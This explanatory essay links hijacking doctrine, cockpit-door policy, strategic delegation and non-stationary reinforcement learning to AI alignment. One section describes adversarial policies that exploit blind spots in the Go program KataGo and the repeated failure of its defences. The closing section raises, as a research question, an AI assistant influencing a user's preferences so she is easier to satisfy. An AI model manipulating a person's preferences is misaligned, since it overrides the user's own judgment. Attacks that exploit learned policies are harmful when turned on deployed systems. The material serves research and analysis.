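A small calculation shows how much depended on one probability. Suppose a crew can comply or resist, and that the costs are as follows. They are illustrative numbers and not estimates from any study. Complying costs 1 if the hijacker has come to bargain and 1,000 if the hijacker is suicidal. Resisting costs 10 against a bargainer, because fights in aircraft are dangerous, and 100 against a suicidal hijacker, because the people on board may die but those on the ground are safer. If p is the chance that the hijacker is suicidal, the expected costs are

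complying = 1 · (1 − p) + 1,000 · p = 1 + 999p

resisting = 10 · (1 − p) + 100 · p = 10 + 90p

The two are equal when 909p = 9, so p = 1/101, or about 1%.

| Chance that the hijacker is suicidal | Expected cost of complying | Expected cost of resisting |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 10 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2.0 | 10.1 |
| 1 in 101 | 10.9 | 10.9 |
| 1 in 20 | 51 | 14.5 |
| 1 in 2 | 500.5 | 55 |

When there is no chance that the hijacker is suicidal, complying leads to one-tenth the loss of resisting. The crew's goal is the same in every row. The threshold is so low because complying reduces the loss by only 9 against a bargainer but increases it by 900 against a suicidal hijacker, so resisting is better once the odds of a suicidal hijacker exceed 9 to 900. If resistance hardly ever worked and led to a loss of 900 against a suicidal hijacker, complying would remain the better choice up to a probability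 of about 8%.

The FAA also did not have to choose between trusting all hijackers and fighting all of them. The 9/11 staff statement on the security system notes that, to the Commission's knowledge, terrorists had never before piloted an airliner themselves in an attack. A hijacker who wants to go to Havana needs the pilot to fly there. The FAA could therefore have kept the Common Strategy but told pilots never to give up the controls. Suppose the loss under this exception would have been 2 against a bargainer and, as with resistance, 100 against a suicidal hijacker. The exception would then have been better than full compliance if p exceeded 1/901, or about 0.1%, though it would have needed a stronger door to be of much use.

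### Why a good record was little help

The Common Strategy had decades of experience behind it, but nearly all of that experience concerned the costs in the first row of the table, the 1 and the 10. It showed how cooperation turns out with hijackers who bargain. However long such a record grows, it provides no information about the cost of cooperating with someone who does not. (Go programs that outplay human champions have lost to unusual opponents for a related reason.)

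The record was too short to show even that suicidal hijackers were rare. Garvey counts nearly 200 hijackings overseas in the ten years before the attacks. Even if none of them had involved a suicidal hijacker, the true rate could still have been one hijacking in a hundred. At that rate, a run of 200 without one would occur about 13% of the time. The chance would fall below 5%, the level at which statisticians commonly begin to rule a hypothesis out, only after about 300 hijackings.

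This calculation also gives the record too much weight, because it treats each hijacker as a random draw from an unchanging population, like the balls from one barrel in Arbital's example. But terrorist groups learn from what works. By the late 1990s, al-Qaeda and others had carried out suicide truck bombings, and in 2000 al-Qaeda used a boat in the same way against the American destroyer *Cole*. The Commission thought it was a short step from there to using an aircraft. A count of recent attacks by the groups most likely to hijack an American plane might have revealed this change, which a count of past hijackings would not have shown.

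An opponent who knows a rule can also choose the plan that the rule helps. The calculation above treated p as a fact that the crew had to estimate, but a group that wants to do as much damage as possible and has members willing to die can decide what p is. When crews comply, a suicide attack does 1,000 in damage and a traditional hijacking does 1, so a group that knows crews comply will choose the suicide attack. The past frequency of suicide attacks is then irrelevant, and the crew should compare the worst that can happen under each rule, which is 1,000 if they comply and 100 if they resist. Following the doctrine could thus make its own assumption false, because each year of reliable cooperation made a suicide hijacking more attractive to anyone prepared to carry one out.

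There is fairly good evidence that the hijackers studied the system, but less evidence that they had read about the Common Strategy in particular. Al-Qaeda's agents took surveillance flights in the United States and abroad. The Commission's staff listed "taking advantage of the in-flight hijacking protocol" among the few challenges that the plotters faced. The Los Angeles Times' *Suicide Hijacking Idea Was Ignored* reports that Thomas Kean, the Commission's chair, said the hijackers had analysed the system and made a plan they were sure would beat it. Their behaviour on board fits this view. They claimed to have bombs, moved passengers away from the cockpit and announced that they were returning to the airport. On American Airlines Flight 11, a hijacker told everyone that they would be okay if they stayed quiet. To benefit from the Common Strategy, the attackers only had to look like the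 hijackers the FAA had written it for until they reached the controls.

### What the passengers of Flight 93 learned

The disguise failed on United Airlines Flight 93. It had left Newark late, and the hijackers did not attack until 9:28 in the morning, 46 minutes after takeoff. By then two aircraft had hit the World Trade Center. At 9:19, a United dispatcher named Ed Ballinger had started, on his own initiative, to warn his flights about cockpit intrusions. His message reached Flight 93 at 9:24. The captain, Jason Dahl, asked him to confirm it, and two minutes later the hijackers broke in.

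Passengers and crew then began telephoning people on the ground. In at least five of the calls they discussed the attacks in New York. One caller said they voted on whether to rush the hijackers. The passengers began their assault at 9:57. The hijackers rolled and pitched the aircraft to throw them off their feet, and then, as the passengers closed in, crashed it into a field in Pennsylvania. Everyone on board died. The Commission believes the target was the Capitol or the White House.

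In the calculation, the calls raised p. Suppose someone on board had initially thought that one hijacker in a thousand was suicidal. Evidence about ten times as likely to come from a suicidal hijacker as from a bargaining one would have been enough to raise that to the 1% threshold. News that other hijackers had flown two airliners into buildings an hour earlier was far stronger evidence than that. The passengers still wanted to survive, but they now had reason to think that cooperating would not help them do so.

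Callers from Flights 11 and 175 had begun to suspect the same thing. They noticed the erratic flying and wondered whether the hijackers were at the controls, and one passenger on Flight 175 predicted that the hijackers would fly into a building. These passengers had to infer the attackers' purpose from a few minutes of strange behaviour, whereas those on Flight 93 had heard what happened to earlier flights and had about half an hour to act on it. The FAA had discussed suicide hijacking for more than three years without changing its training. Its evidence was much weaker than the passengers', and it also had to amend a procedure and persuade the industry.

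### Locked doors and the threat inside

Stronger cockpit doors alone would probably not have prevented the attacks. When reinforced doors were discussed in early 2001, the head of the pilots' union security committee said he would open even a vault if hijackers had a noose around a flight attendant's neck. The doors became useful once crews also had orders to keep them shut. After the attacks, regulators required both the stronger doors and keeping them shut, and airlines fitted doors that someone in the cockpit could lock against everyone outside.

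The cockpit door lock protected against intruders by letting whoever was in the cockpit decide who could enter. On March 24, 2015, that person was Andreas Lubitz, the co-pilot of Germanwings Flight 9525 from Barcelona to Düsseldorf. *Accident to the Airbus A320-211 registered D-AIPX and operated by Germanwings*, the report by the French air accident investigation agency (BEA), says that Lubitz waited until he was alone and then set the autopilot to descend. He kept the door locked while others tried the keypad, called on the interphone and knocked. The aircraft hit a mountain in the French Alps, killing all 150 people on board. The BEA found that the security requirements for the door had made it impossible to get in.

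The danger of a murderous pilot was known before 2015, and even before 2001. The EgyptAir crash, which a pilot probably caused deliberately, had happened less than two years before the September attacks. In 2013, the captain of a Mozambican airliner locked himself in the cockpit and flew the aircraft into the ground in Namibia. The designers of the new doors had a good reason to concentrate on intruders, who had just killed nearly 3,000 people, but the defence they chose would also help a murderous pilot.

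The doors were not necessarily a mistake, because they may have prevented more deaths than they caused. Nobody can count the hijackings they deterred by keeping the controls out of reach. Garvey describes this as a general frustration of aviation security, where success is the absence of failure. After a few years without attacks, it can be hard to tell whether a defence is working perfectly or is no longer needed.

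Within three days of the Germanwings crash, the European Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) recommended that at least two crew members, one of them a qualified pilot, stay in the cockpit at all times, as reported in AIN's *EASA Changes Position Minimum Cockpit Occupancy* (2015). EASA called the advice temporary and said that it might review it. The original terms let airlines adopt equivalent measures instead if they had assessed the risks, according to EASA's *Summary of survey results* (2016), which reports on a survey about how well the advice had worked.

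The two-person rule makes sure that a pilot who wants to crash is not alone behind the locked cockpit door, but it also brings in another person whom the airline has to trust. According to FlightGlobal, an EASA task force found no evidence that giving cabin crew temporary access had caused any incident, and some airlines screened their crew more closely or excluded temporary staff from the task. The task force saw no need to change the locks, because it thought the two-person rule dealt well enough with their misuse. It expected more from better medical assessment of pilots.

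The final report by the BEA, the French investigators, did not recommend a compulsory second person in the cockpit or any change to the doors, according to Euronews' *Germanwings crash BEA calls for less medical secrecy for pilots* (2016). The investigators argued that no system could keep out threats from both sides of the door. Any lock has to let one person overrule another, so every design benefits some possible attacker. The BEA instead wanted limits on medical secrecy, and help for pilots who hide an illness because they fear losing their licence. Measures like these reduce the number of dangerous people in cockpits, so they help whatever the rule about the door.

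In July 2016, EASA replaced its advice and let airlines decide, after a risk assessment, whether to keep two people in the cockpit, according to the Flight Safety Foundation. EASA (2026) revised the advice again on May 18, 2026. By then, a research project it had run for the European Union had concluded that reinforced doors are essential against intruders but can create risks of their own, especially when a pilot falls ill. According to EASA, the project also found that having two people in the cockpit can reduce those risks. A pilot who collapses alone behind a locked door is a danger without any hostile intent, so the case for a second person no longer depends only on how common pilots like Lubitz are.

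### Objectives chosen for their effect on rivals

The Common Strategy became dangerous partly because its opponents could predict how crews would behave. In other situations, an agent gains from being predictable. Economists have studied this in companies, where an owner may earn more profit by giving a manager an objective other than profit, a practice now known as strategic delegation. John Vickers proposed the idea in *Delegation and the Theory of the Firm* (1985). Chaim Fershtman and Kenneth Judd developed it in *Equilibrium Incentives in Oligopoly* (1987), as did Steven Sklivas in *The Strategic Choice of Managerial Incentives* (1987).

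In these models, the owners of two competing firms first choose how to pay their managers. The managers see each other's pay schemes and then decide how much to produce or what price to charge. In Vickers's model, managers care about output as well as profit, while in the models of Fershtman and Judd and of Sklivas, they care about a mixture of profit and sales revenue. The example below uses a bonus for each unit sold. The owner reduces the manager's basic salary to offset the bonus, which therefore changes what the manager wants without adding to the firm's costs.

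Suppose that the firms sell the same product and choose quantities q and q′. The more they sell between them, the lower the price. If the units are scaled so that demand minus cost is 1, each unit earns a margin of 1 − q − q′, and the first firm's profit is

profit = q · (1 − q − q′)

A manager who receives a bonus of b per unit maximises this profit plus b · q. The best choice is

q = (1 + b − q′) / 2

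The rival's manager follows the same formula with the two quantities exchanged. Without bonuses, each firm produces 1/3 and earns 1/9, or about 0.111. If the first owner alone offers a bonus of 1/4, the two formulas together give outputs of 1/2 for the first firm and 1/4 for the rival. The margin falls from 1/3 to 1/4, but the first firm sells enough more that its profit rises to 0.125.

| Situation | First firm's output | Rival's output | First firm's profit | Rival's profit |
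|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both managers maximise profit | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.111 | 0.111 |
| First manager has the bonus | 0.500 | 0.250 | 0.125 | 0.063 |
| Both managers have the bonus | 0.417 | 0.417 | 0.069 | 0.069 |
| Rival leaves, bonus stays | 0.625 | none | 0.234 | none |
| Rival leaves, no bonus | 0.500 | none | 0.250 | none |

The whole gain comes from the rival's reaction. The rival's manager knows that the bonus will make the first manager sell aggressively and that matching those sales would push the price too low, so the rival cuts production. If the owner instead told a profit-maximising manager to threaten high output, the rival would not cut production, because it would know that the manager had no reason to carry out the threat.

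The rival's owner can do the same. If both firms have a bonus of 1/4, each earns only 0.069, down from the 0.111 they would earn if neither had one. But an owner who dropped the bonus while the rival kept one would earn even less, 0.063. If both owners can choose any bonus, they settle on 1/5 and earn 0.08 each. Customers benefit because the firms produce more and charge less than they would without bonuses.

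The first firm's bonus was correct because the firm had a rival, and it loses its purpose if that rival goes out of business. The manager still pushes for sales and produces 0.625 instead of the optimal 0.5, so the owner earns 0.234 instead of 0.25. This loss of about 6% is small compared with the catastrophe of the hijackings, mainly because a little overproduction reduces profit only slightly when nobody is trying to exploit it.

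A rival who does not react causes a larger loss. If a state-owned company with a production quota of 1/3 replaced the competitor, a manager with the bonus would produce about 0.458, and the owner would earn 0.095, 14% less than the 0.111 available without the bonus. The bonus, like the Common Strategy, worked by influencing an opponent who responds to incentives, and it does harm when the opponent has a fixed plan.

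How firms compete also matters. Suppose they sell slightly different products and choose prices. The first firm sells 1 − p + 0.5p′ units, where p is its price and p′ the rival's, and production costs nothing. If both managers maximise profit, each charges 0.667 and earns 0.444. With the same bonus of 1/4, the first manager lowers the price to 0.533 to sell more, and the rival responds by cutting its price to 0.633. The first firm's profit falls to 0.418. An aggressive manager makes the rival more aggressive under price competition, whereas under quantity competition the rival cuts its output.

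The owner should now make the manager less keen on sales instead. A charge of about 0.09 per unit sold would lead the manager to raise the price and the rival to raise its own, increasing profit slightly, to 0.446. The models of Fershtman and Judd and of Sklivas show the same reversal. A firm that used to plan production a season ahead and now changes its prices online every day could therefore find that its old sales bonus reduces profit, even though its competitor and its goal are the same.

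All of this requires the rival to know about the bonus and believe it will last. If the first owner introduces the bonus in secret, the rival keeps producing 1/3 and the owner earns 0.095, the same as against the company with a quota. Even if the bonus is public, once the rival has cut its output to 1/4, the first owner would do best to cancel the bonus quietly and tell the manager to maximise profit. The manager would then produce 3/8, and the firm would earn 0.141 instead of 0.125. A rival who expects this will not cut its output.

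Critics of the theory object that real pay schemes rarely meet these conditions. Many contracts are private, and an owner and a manager can secretly rewrite theirs if both stand to gain. *Game-Playing Agents* (1991), by Michael Katz, examines contracts that rivals cannot see. Listed companies in many countries must publish executive pay, and an owner can hire someone with a long reputation for pursuing market share, which is harder to fake than a contract. But a published pay scheme does not reveal private understandings, so the theory probably fits best where changing course is slow and visible to everyone.

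That also makes a once-correct objective harder to change, a drawback to weigh against the general value of commitment. An owner might convince the rival that the sales bonus will stay by signing a five-year contract and building a sales department around it. If the rival closes down in the second year, the contract still has at least three years to run, and the department is full of people whose jobs depend on selling too much.

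## How learning systems cope with a changing environment

A learning program can revise its behaviour at every step, unlike a firm tied by contract to an outdated sales bonus for years. But most reinforcement learning methods assume that rewards and transition probabilities stay fixed during learning. Researchers call an environment non-stationary if either changes. They have worked out how much reward a learner must expect to lose in such an environment and how often it should discard what it has learned.

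### Measuring change and loss

The simplest version of the problem has no states. For example, a shop might place 10,000 orders, each with one of four suppliers, and see only how well the chosen supplier performs. Each order earns a reward between 0 and 1, and a supplier's average reward may change over time. Researchers call this a bandit problem, after the slot machines known as one-armed bandits.

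Suppose one supplier fills all of a shop's first 5,000 orders and none of the next 5,000, while another does the reverse. If the shop always uses the same supplier, 5,000 orders are filled. If it switches from the first to the second after 5,000 orders, all 10,000 are filled. Static regret compares a learner with the best single choice, so a shop that never switches has a static regret of zero. Dynamic regret compares the learner with the best choice at each moment, so the same shop has a dynamic regret of 5,000. *Model-Based Reinforcement Learning for Control under Time-Varying Dynamics* (2026) uses dynamic regret because static regret is inappropriate when the best policy may change.

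No learner can keep dynamic regret low if everything may change at every step, so theorists cap the total amount of change. Besbes, Gur and Zeevi (2013), in *Non-stationary Stochastic Optimization*, introduced this cap and named it the variation budget. For the shop, it is a number V such that

Σ_t max_a |μ_t(a) − μ_{t−1}(a)| ≤ V

where μ_t(a) is the average reward of supplier a at order t. The two suppliers who swapped places used up a budget of 1, because the largest change in any average reward was 1 and it happened once. Ten such swaps would use up 10, and so would a thousand changes of 0.01. The budget limits how much changes in total but not when. In a full Markov decision process, the budget also covers changes in the transition probabilities.

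### Forgetting and starting again

Old experience can keep a learner making the wrong choice long after the environment changes. Suppose a shop earns 1 per order from one supplier for 5,000 orders and 0 per order after that, while another supplier always earns it 0.5. If the shop judges suppliers by their average over all orders, the first supplier's average will fall to 0.5 only after 5,000 bad orders. If it counts only the last 100 orders from each supplier, the average will fall to 0.5 after 50.

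The most direct way to forget is to count only recent data or give old data less weight. But the shop then also forgets what it knew about suppliers it has stopped using, so it has to keep trying them. Mao, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Model-Free Non-Stationary RL*, describe this as a trade-off between remembering and forgetting, in addition to the usual one between exploring and using what one already knows.

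Their own algorithm, RestartQ-UCB, erases everything on a schedule. For every state and action, the program keeps an estimate of the total reward that will follow, known as a Q-value. It then works as follows:

1. Set every estimate to the highest total that is possible.
2. In each state, take the action with the highest estimate.
3. Lower the estimates as evidence comes in, leaving a margin for uncertainty.
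4. After a fixed number of episodes, erase everything and return to step 1.

The high starting values lead the program to try untested actions until poor results lower those values. A restart makes every value high again, so the program retries actions that were once bad and can detect when one has become good. In a simulated task with sudden changes, Mao and colleagues found that RestartQ-UCB collected 1.36 times as much reward as the same program without restarts, and 2.52 times as much as a program that restarted but explored mostly at random.

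A third method is to restart only when the data suggest that something has changed. This avoids unnecessary restarts, but it needs a reliable test for change.

### Choosing a restart interval

The best restart interval balances two sources of loss. Let T be the total number of steps (earlier formulas used T for the transition probability), A the number of actions and H the number of steps between restarts.

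A good learner in an unchanging bandit problem loses about √(AH) over H steps while it finds the best action. There are T/H intervals, so learning costs T√(A/H) in total. Longer intervals make this smaller. On the other hand, if the average rewards change by some amount during an interval, outdated estimates can cost the learner up to about that amount at each of the H steps. Added up over all the intervals, this comes to at most HV. Leaving out constant factors,

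cost = T√(A/H) + HV

Setting the derivative with respect to H to zero gives

H = (T√A / 2V)^(2/3)

For the shop, T is 10,000 and A is 4. The best interval is 100 orders if V is 10 and 25 orders if V is 80, so eight times as much change requires four times as many restarts. RestartQ-UCB follows the same rule, since its number of restarts grows with the two-thirds power of the variation budget. Institutions face a similar trade-off when they decide how often to review a policy.

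With the best interval, total regret is about 1.9 · A^(1/3) · V^(1/3) · T^(2/3). If the total amount of change, V, is fixed, regret grows more slowly than time, so the average regret per step shrinks towards zero. It shrinks more slowly than in an unchanging environment, where total regret can grow as √T. Besbes and colleagues showed that for several kinds of problem no method can improve on the rate V^(1/3)T^(2/3), even if V stays constant as T grows.

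Mao and colleagues proved the same rate for Markov decision processes and showed that no algorithm can do fundamentally better. To prove this limit, they divided time into segments and gave the learner a new, difficult problem in each, designed so that nothing from earlier segments helps. The gap between their algorithm's guarantee and the limit depends only on the length of an episode.

### What it costs not to know how much will change

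The formula for H requires V, which depends on the future, so the shop has to guess it. The table shows what happens to the shop if the guess is wrong.

| True variation | Restart interval | Cost of learning | Cost of outdated estimates | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100 (best) | 2,000 | 1,000 | 3,000 |
| 10 | 25 | 4,000 | 250 | 4,250 |
| 80 | 25 (best) | 4,000 | 2,000 | 6,000 |
| 80 | 100 | 2,000 | 8,000 | 10,000 |

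If a shop expects too much change and restarts too often, the bound on its lost earnings is about 40% higher than it needed to be. If it expects too little, the bound rises to 10,000, which is everything the shop could have earned, so it guarantees nothing. In this example at least, overestimating the amount of change is safer.

A learner can also search for a good restart interval as it learns. The Double-Restart algorithm of Mao and colleagues divides time into phases, tries a different restart frequency in each, and gradually favours the frequencies that yield the most reward. This adds a term that grows as T^(3/4). Over a million steps, T^(3/4) is about 32,000, while T^(2/3) is 10,000.

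*Non-stationary Reinforcement Learning without Prior Knowledge* (Wei and Luo, 2021) removed the extra term. Their method, MASTER, runs many copies of an ordinary learning algorithm over blocks of 1, 2, 4, 8 and more steps. After every step, it runs two tests for change and restarts if either detects one. It achieves the T^(2/3) rate without knowing the budget. Mao and colleagues object that it is complicated and needs a lot of memory, and that its guarantee worsens faster as episodes get longer.

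*Is Prior-Free Black-Box Non-Stationary Reinforcement Learning Feasible?* (2024) questions MASTER's tests for detecting change. A learner with no prior knowledge cannot tell exactly when the environment has changed too much for its guarantee to hold, so MASTER relies on indirect signs. If the tests never detect anything, MASTER essentially just runs its copies on a random schedule. A proof about long-run performance therefore does not show how well the method works over a realistic period.

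Some changes leave no sign in the rewards a learner receives. If the shop's current supplier stays the same and a neglected one improves, the shop will notice nothing until it places an order with the neglected one. Zhang (2026), in *Variance-Aware Non-Stationary Bandits*, calculates the price of checking when rewards contain no random noise. Suppose one of n neglected actions may become better than the current one by an amount g, and the learner is willing to lose r on checks if nothing ever changes. Without constants, the best possible guarantee against a single improvement is then a regret of

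g√(nT) + g²nT / (r + gn)

or gT if that is smaller. For three neglected suppliers, a possible improvement of 0.5 and 10,000 orders, a shop that will spend 10 on checks risks losing about 740. If it will spend 100, it risks about 160. Checking works like insurance, and the premium is wasted if nothing improves.

A learner that knows the budget is small can avoid most of this extra loss by permanently dropping any action too far behind to catch up. Zhang proves that a single policy meant for every possible budget must in some cases lose at least (T/A)^(1/4) times as much as a policy that knows the budget, up to a constant factor. For the shop, (T/A)^(1/4) is about 7. This doesn't contradict MASTER's guarantee, which covers the worst case with noisy rewards, where knowing the budget helps less.

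### Less wasteful restarts

Nonaka, Ambrozak and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Restarts in Non-Stationary Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, point out that RestartQ-UCB discards everything it has learned at each restart, and restarts on schedule even if its policy still works well. They propose a partial restart, which raises each estimate only by the most its true value could have changed. This preserves much of what the program has learned, but the program must be given the variation budget.

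They also propose an adaptive rule for deciding when to restart. The program measures how long it took to learn the task at the beginning and divides the remaining time into n windows of that length. It restarts if

n · (current reward) < (reward while learning) + (n − 1) · (best reward)

where each reward is the total for one window. Suppose the program earned 20 in the window when it was learning, has earned up to 100 since, and now earns 90. With ten windows left, it expects 900 if it carries on and 920 if it restarts, so it restarts. With five windows left, it expects 450 and 420, so it carries on, because there isn't enough time to recover the cost of relearning.

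A third version resets only the estimates that recent experience casts doubt on. In simulations, the new methods reduced dynamic regret relative to RestartQ-UCB by up to 74% in one environment and 91% in another. Nonaka and colleagues hope the new methods keep RestartQ-UCB's guarantees but do not prove that they do. Their adaptive rule also has the blind spot that Zhang describes. It can miss an improvement in an action the program neglects, because the improvement may not lower the program's current reward.

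Lee, Jin and colleagues (2024) argue in *Pausing Policy Learning in Non-stationary Reinforcement Learning* that updating a policy continuously, whenever computing power allows, is right in an unchanging environment but can be wrong in a changing one. They give the example of a recommendation system that can predict that a user's taste will change but not when it will. If the system moves too quickly towards the forecast, it recommends the wrong things while the old taste lasts, and if it moves too slowly, its recommendations lag behind the new taste. Their program updates its policy towards a forecast for a while, then leaves it unchanged until the next forecast.

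"Pausing Policy Learning in Non-stationary Reinforcement Learning" proves that pausing updates for the right length of time lowers an upper bound on dynamic regret, the reward lost by not following the best policy at each moment. This doesn't guarantee that the regret itself falls, so the experiments matter. In two simulated robot tasks with changing rewards, the paper's program usually earned more than a standard one that updated continuously. Part of this advantage may come from forecasting, which the standard program did not do. The better evidence for pausing is that versions of the paper's program that spent more time updating did not tend to earn higher rewards.

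### Where the guarantees end

All these guarantees depend on the world changing slowly enough in total. If the shop places 20,000 orders instead of 10,000 and V stays at 10, its average loss per order falls from 0.30 to about 0.24. But if V doubles to 20 because suppliers keep changing at the same pace, the best interval is still 100 orders and the average loss stays at 0.30, however long the shop continues. Besbes and colleagues proved that no method can avoid regret proportional to time when total change is also proportional to time.

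A low average loss is also a poor guide to the worst single step. In these models, the loss at each step is at most 1, and the learner always gets another turn. Restarting can increase the danger because the learner has to try every action again. Suppose one of the four actions has a 1% chance of destroying the system each time it is taken. A learner that restarts every 100 steps and tries each action at least once per interval will take that action at least 100 times in 10,000 steps if it survives, and its chance of surviving is at most 37%. An airline could not safely use such a method to find out whether hijackers have become suicidal.

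An agent that learns also makes the environment non-stationary for other agents, because its behaviour is part of their environment. For example, an opponent in rock-paper-scissors could use up any variation budget by switching between Rock and Scissors every round.

An opponent who knows when the learner restarts can also time changes to do the most damage. Suppose the shop restarts every 100 orders and a hostile supplier can cause ten full-sized changes. These can spoil nearly 1,000 orders if each comes just after the shop has settled on a choice, but hardly any if each comes just before a restart. The term HV already allows for the worst timing, so the guarantee holds as long as the changes stay within the budget. But an opponent has no reason to stay within it, and one that causes a change after every restart, once the shop has settled, can spoil nearly every order. Restarting at random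 moments makes the timing harder to exploit but does not limit how often the opponent causes changes.

Mao and colleagues study a learner that shares a reward with a slowly changing partner whose actions it cannot see. They assume that the number of times the partner changes what it would do in some situation grows more slowly than time. If a poor choice by one partner can also do only limited damage to the team, the learner's average reward approaches a fixed fraction of the best the team could achieve. For an opponent that changes arbitrarily, they cite earlier work showing that it is computationally hard to keep regret growing more slowly than time.

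### Superhuman Go programs and weak opponents

In the board game Go, a learned policy failed against a new kind of opponent. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2022) describes an attack on KataGo, then the strongest publicly available Go program. KataGo had learned by playing against itself, so its opponent in training always had the same strength and habits as it did.

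The researchers trained an adversary by playing it against a fixed copy of KataGo. The adversary could get the KataGo network's evaluation of any position but could not see the network's weights. It learned only from its own moves, so that it would learn to exploit KataGo rather than imitate it.

The first adversary won 99.9% of its games against KataGo when KataGo played without searching through possible moves. It led KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead on points. The researchers then stopped KataGo from passing in such positions, and the adversary lost all of its next 1,000 games. They trained a second adversary with about 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo. This one led KataGo to build a large ring of stones and then captured the ring.

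This second adversary won 95.7% of games against the modified KataGo when KataGo examined 4,096 positions per move, which makes it far stronger than the best human players. Against the original version, the adversary still won 72% of games when KataGo examined ten million positions per move. KataGo usually estimated its chance of winning at above 99% until shortly before the capture. Yet the adversary lost to human amateurs. One of the researchers, a strong Go player, learned the adversary's strategy and won more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo program online.

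In December 2022, KataGo's developers began starting 0.08% of its practice games from positions where the trap was already under way. The program gradually learned to beat the old adversary. After further training, however, the adversary used a variation on the trap to win 47% of games when KataGo searched 4,096 positions per move.

Later defences had the same weakness. *Beyond the Board*, an account by researchers at FAR.AI, reports that a new adversary beat the December 2023 version of KataGo in 65% of games when KataGo searched 4,096 positions per move, and in 27% when it searched 65,536. *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) reports another adversary that beat the May 2024 version in 56% of games even at 65,536 positions per move.

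They also put KataGo through nine rounds in which it learned to beat the latest adversary and the adversary then learned to beat it again. The final program could beat all the adversaries it had trained against, but a new adversary trained with less than 5% of the program's computing power still won 81% of games when KataGo searched 512 positions per move. Replacing the type of neural network did not stop the attacks either. The training did give some protection, because the attacks became harder when the defended programs searched more deeply.

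KataGo's objective, winning at Go, remained correct throughout. Training counted every defeat as a defeat, so KataGo received accurate feedback on its mistakes. It learned to beat the opponents it met, but those lessons did not carry over to slightly different ones, although a novice can easily learn to defend against the whole family of traps. For KataGo, each new adversary was much like a new segment in Mao and colleagues' proof, where earlier experience is of little use.

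### When the reward itself is wrong

All these methods assume that the score is accurate. The variation budget allows rewards to change, but the methods still assume that the learner receives the new rewards as they change. If people come to want something else and nobody updates the score, the learner will adapt to other changes but not to that one.

Adaptation can then make matters worse. Suppose the manager of the building firm is a learning program with an adaptive restart rule. When the chance of finding a plot of land falls from 1/15 to 1/100, the program's average score from building falls from about 1.24 to 0.21. This drop triggers a restart, in which the program tries its options again and learns that holding an empty plot scores 1.

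The program has gone from earning the owner 0.19 per step to losing 1 per step, even though it has adapted well as measured by the pay scheme and its dynamic regret has almost stopped growing. A program that never noticed the change would have kept building, which was still the right thing to do. Nothing in the scores could have revealed the mistake, because the manager's scores were higher after it stopped building than before the restart.

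### Cyber defenders with new priorities

If the learner cannot discover that its objective is wrong, people have to tell it, and they may not have time to retrain it. *Alignment of Autonomous Cyber Defense Agents via Adaptive Policy Shaping* (Mujtaba, Ravichandran and colleagues, 2026) studies this problem with programs that defend a simulated computer network. A defender can monitor machines, remove malicious software, set up decoys or restore a machine from a clean copy. Its original reward penalises compromised machines and the interruptions from restoring them, but leaves out three servers that handle logins, data and the public website.

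The researchers then supposed that the operators wanted to protect these servers. Depending on the operators' priority, the defender had to protect the confidentiality of data, its integrity or the availability of services. The method leaves the trained policy as it is and adds a second policy, which favours actions that serve the new priority. At each step, the defender chooses its action with the probabilities

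(1 − α) · (original policy) + α · (new policy)

where α is between 0 and 1. An adaptive version sets α to 1 when it sees that an attacker has damaged one of the relevant servers, and otherwise to 0. For comparison, the researchers also retrained defenders with a bonus for actions that served the new priority.

The table gives results for availability, which involves all three kinds of server, against an attacker that targets those servers. Aligned actions are the share of steps in which the defender chose an action that served the new priority. Damage is a weighted measure of harm to the critical servers. The larger network had more critical servers and longer games, so its rewards can't be compared directly with the smaller network's.

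| Defender | Aligned actions, 16 machines | Damage | Original reward | Aligned actions, 46 machines | Damage | Original reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only monitors | 0 | 0.61 | −3,199 | 0 | 0.56 | −8,343 |
| Original policy | 0 | 0.61 | −588 | 0 | 0.59 | −2,102 |
| Equal mixture (α = 0.5) | 0.53 | 0.15 | −1,947 | 0.50 | 0.14 | −11,627 |
| New policy only (α = 1) | 1.00 | 0.09 | −5,492 | 1.00 | 0.08 | −29,726 |
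| Adaptive | 0.52 | 0.08 | −1,842 | 0.51 | 0.08 | −11,206 |
| Retrained with a large bonus | 0.89 | 0.01 | −1,146 | 0.06 | 0.48 | −2,974 |

The original policy protected the critical servers no better than a defender that only watched. On the small network, the adaptive defender reduced the damage from 0.61 to 0.08 without retraining, although retraining gave better results on all three measures. On the larger network, retraining mostly failed for availability, but the adaptive method still kept damage at 0.08. Mujtaba and colleagues suspect that the bonus became too rare for the program to learn from as the number of possible states and actions grew.

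The share of aligned actions is a weak measure of success here. A defender that follows the new policy half the time will almost automatically score about 0.5, so the fall in damage is better evidence. The harm to the rest of the network also varied widely. For availability on the larger network, the adaptive defender scored worse on the original reward than a defender that only watched. For confidentiality, which involves fewer servers, it scored −3,264 on the same network, far better than the defender that only watched.

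The method also requires the operators to say which servers matter and which actions protect them. The attackers in the study followed fixed programs and did not learn to exploit the rule for switching. Even so, the adaptive defender always reacted a little late, because it sees damage to a server only one step after it happens. Until then, it follows a policy that gives the server no protection. Mujtaba and colleagues suggest switching at early signs of an attack instead of waiting for damage.

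## Keeping an AI system's objective in step with changing human values

The cyber defenders' operators knew their priorities had changed and could tell the program what they now wanted. People's values usually change more slowly, often without anyone noticing, and an AI system that talks to someone every day may contribute to the change. In *Understanding the Process of Human-AI Value Alignment*, McKinlay, De Vos and colleagues (2025) reviewed 172 papers on value alignment and defined it as an ongoing process between humans and autonomous agents. Most training methods still fit a system to one fixed set of preferences.

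Suppose a woman with health problems asks her AI assistant to refuse any future request she makes for unhealthy food, but later tells it to ignore that instruction and order her a burger. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, use a similar example to ask which of a person's preferences an AI system should serve when they differ over time. The assistant could side with her earlier self or her present one. It could also ease her worries about her health in the meantime, which would make her easier to please and leave her content with the result.

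### Rewards that change with the person

To study such cases, Carroll and colleagues extend the Markov decision process into a dynamic reward Markov decision process. It has five parts:

- a set S of states of the outside world
- a set Θ of "cognitive states" the person might be in, which cover preferences but also beliefs and moods
- a set A of actions for the AI system
- a transition function T(s′, θ′ | s, θ, a), the probability that action a leads from state s and cognitive state θ to s′ and θ′
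- a reward function R_θ(s, a, s′) for each cognitive state θ

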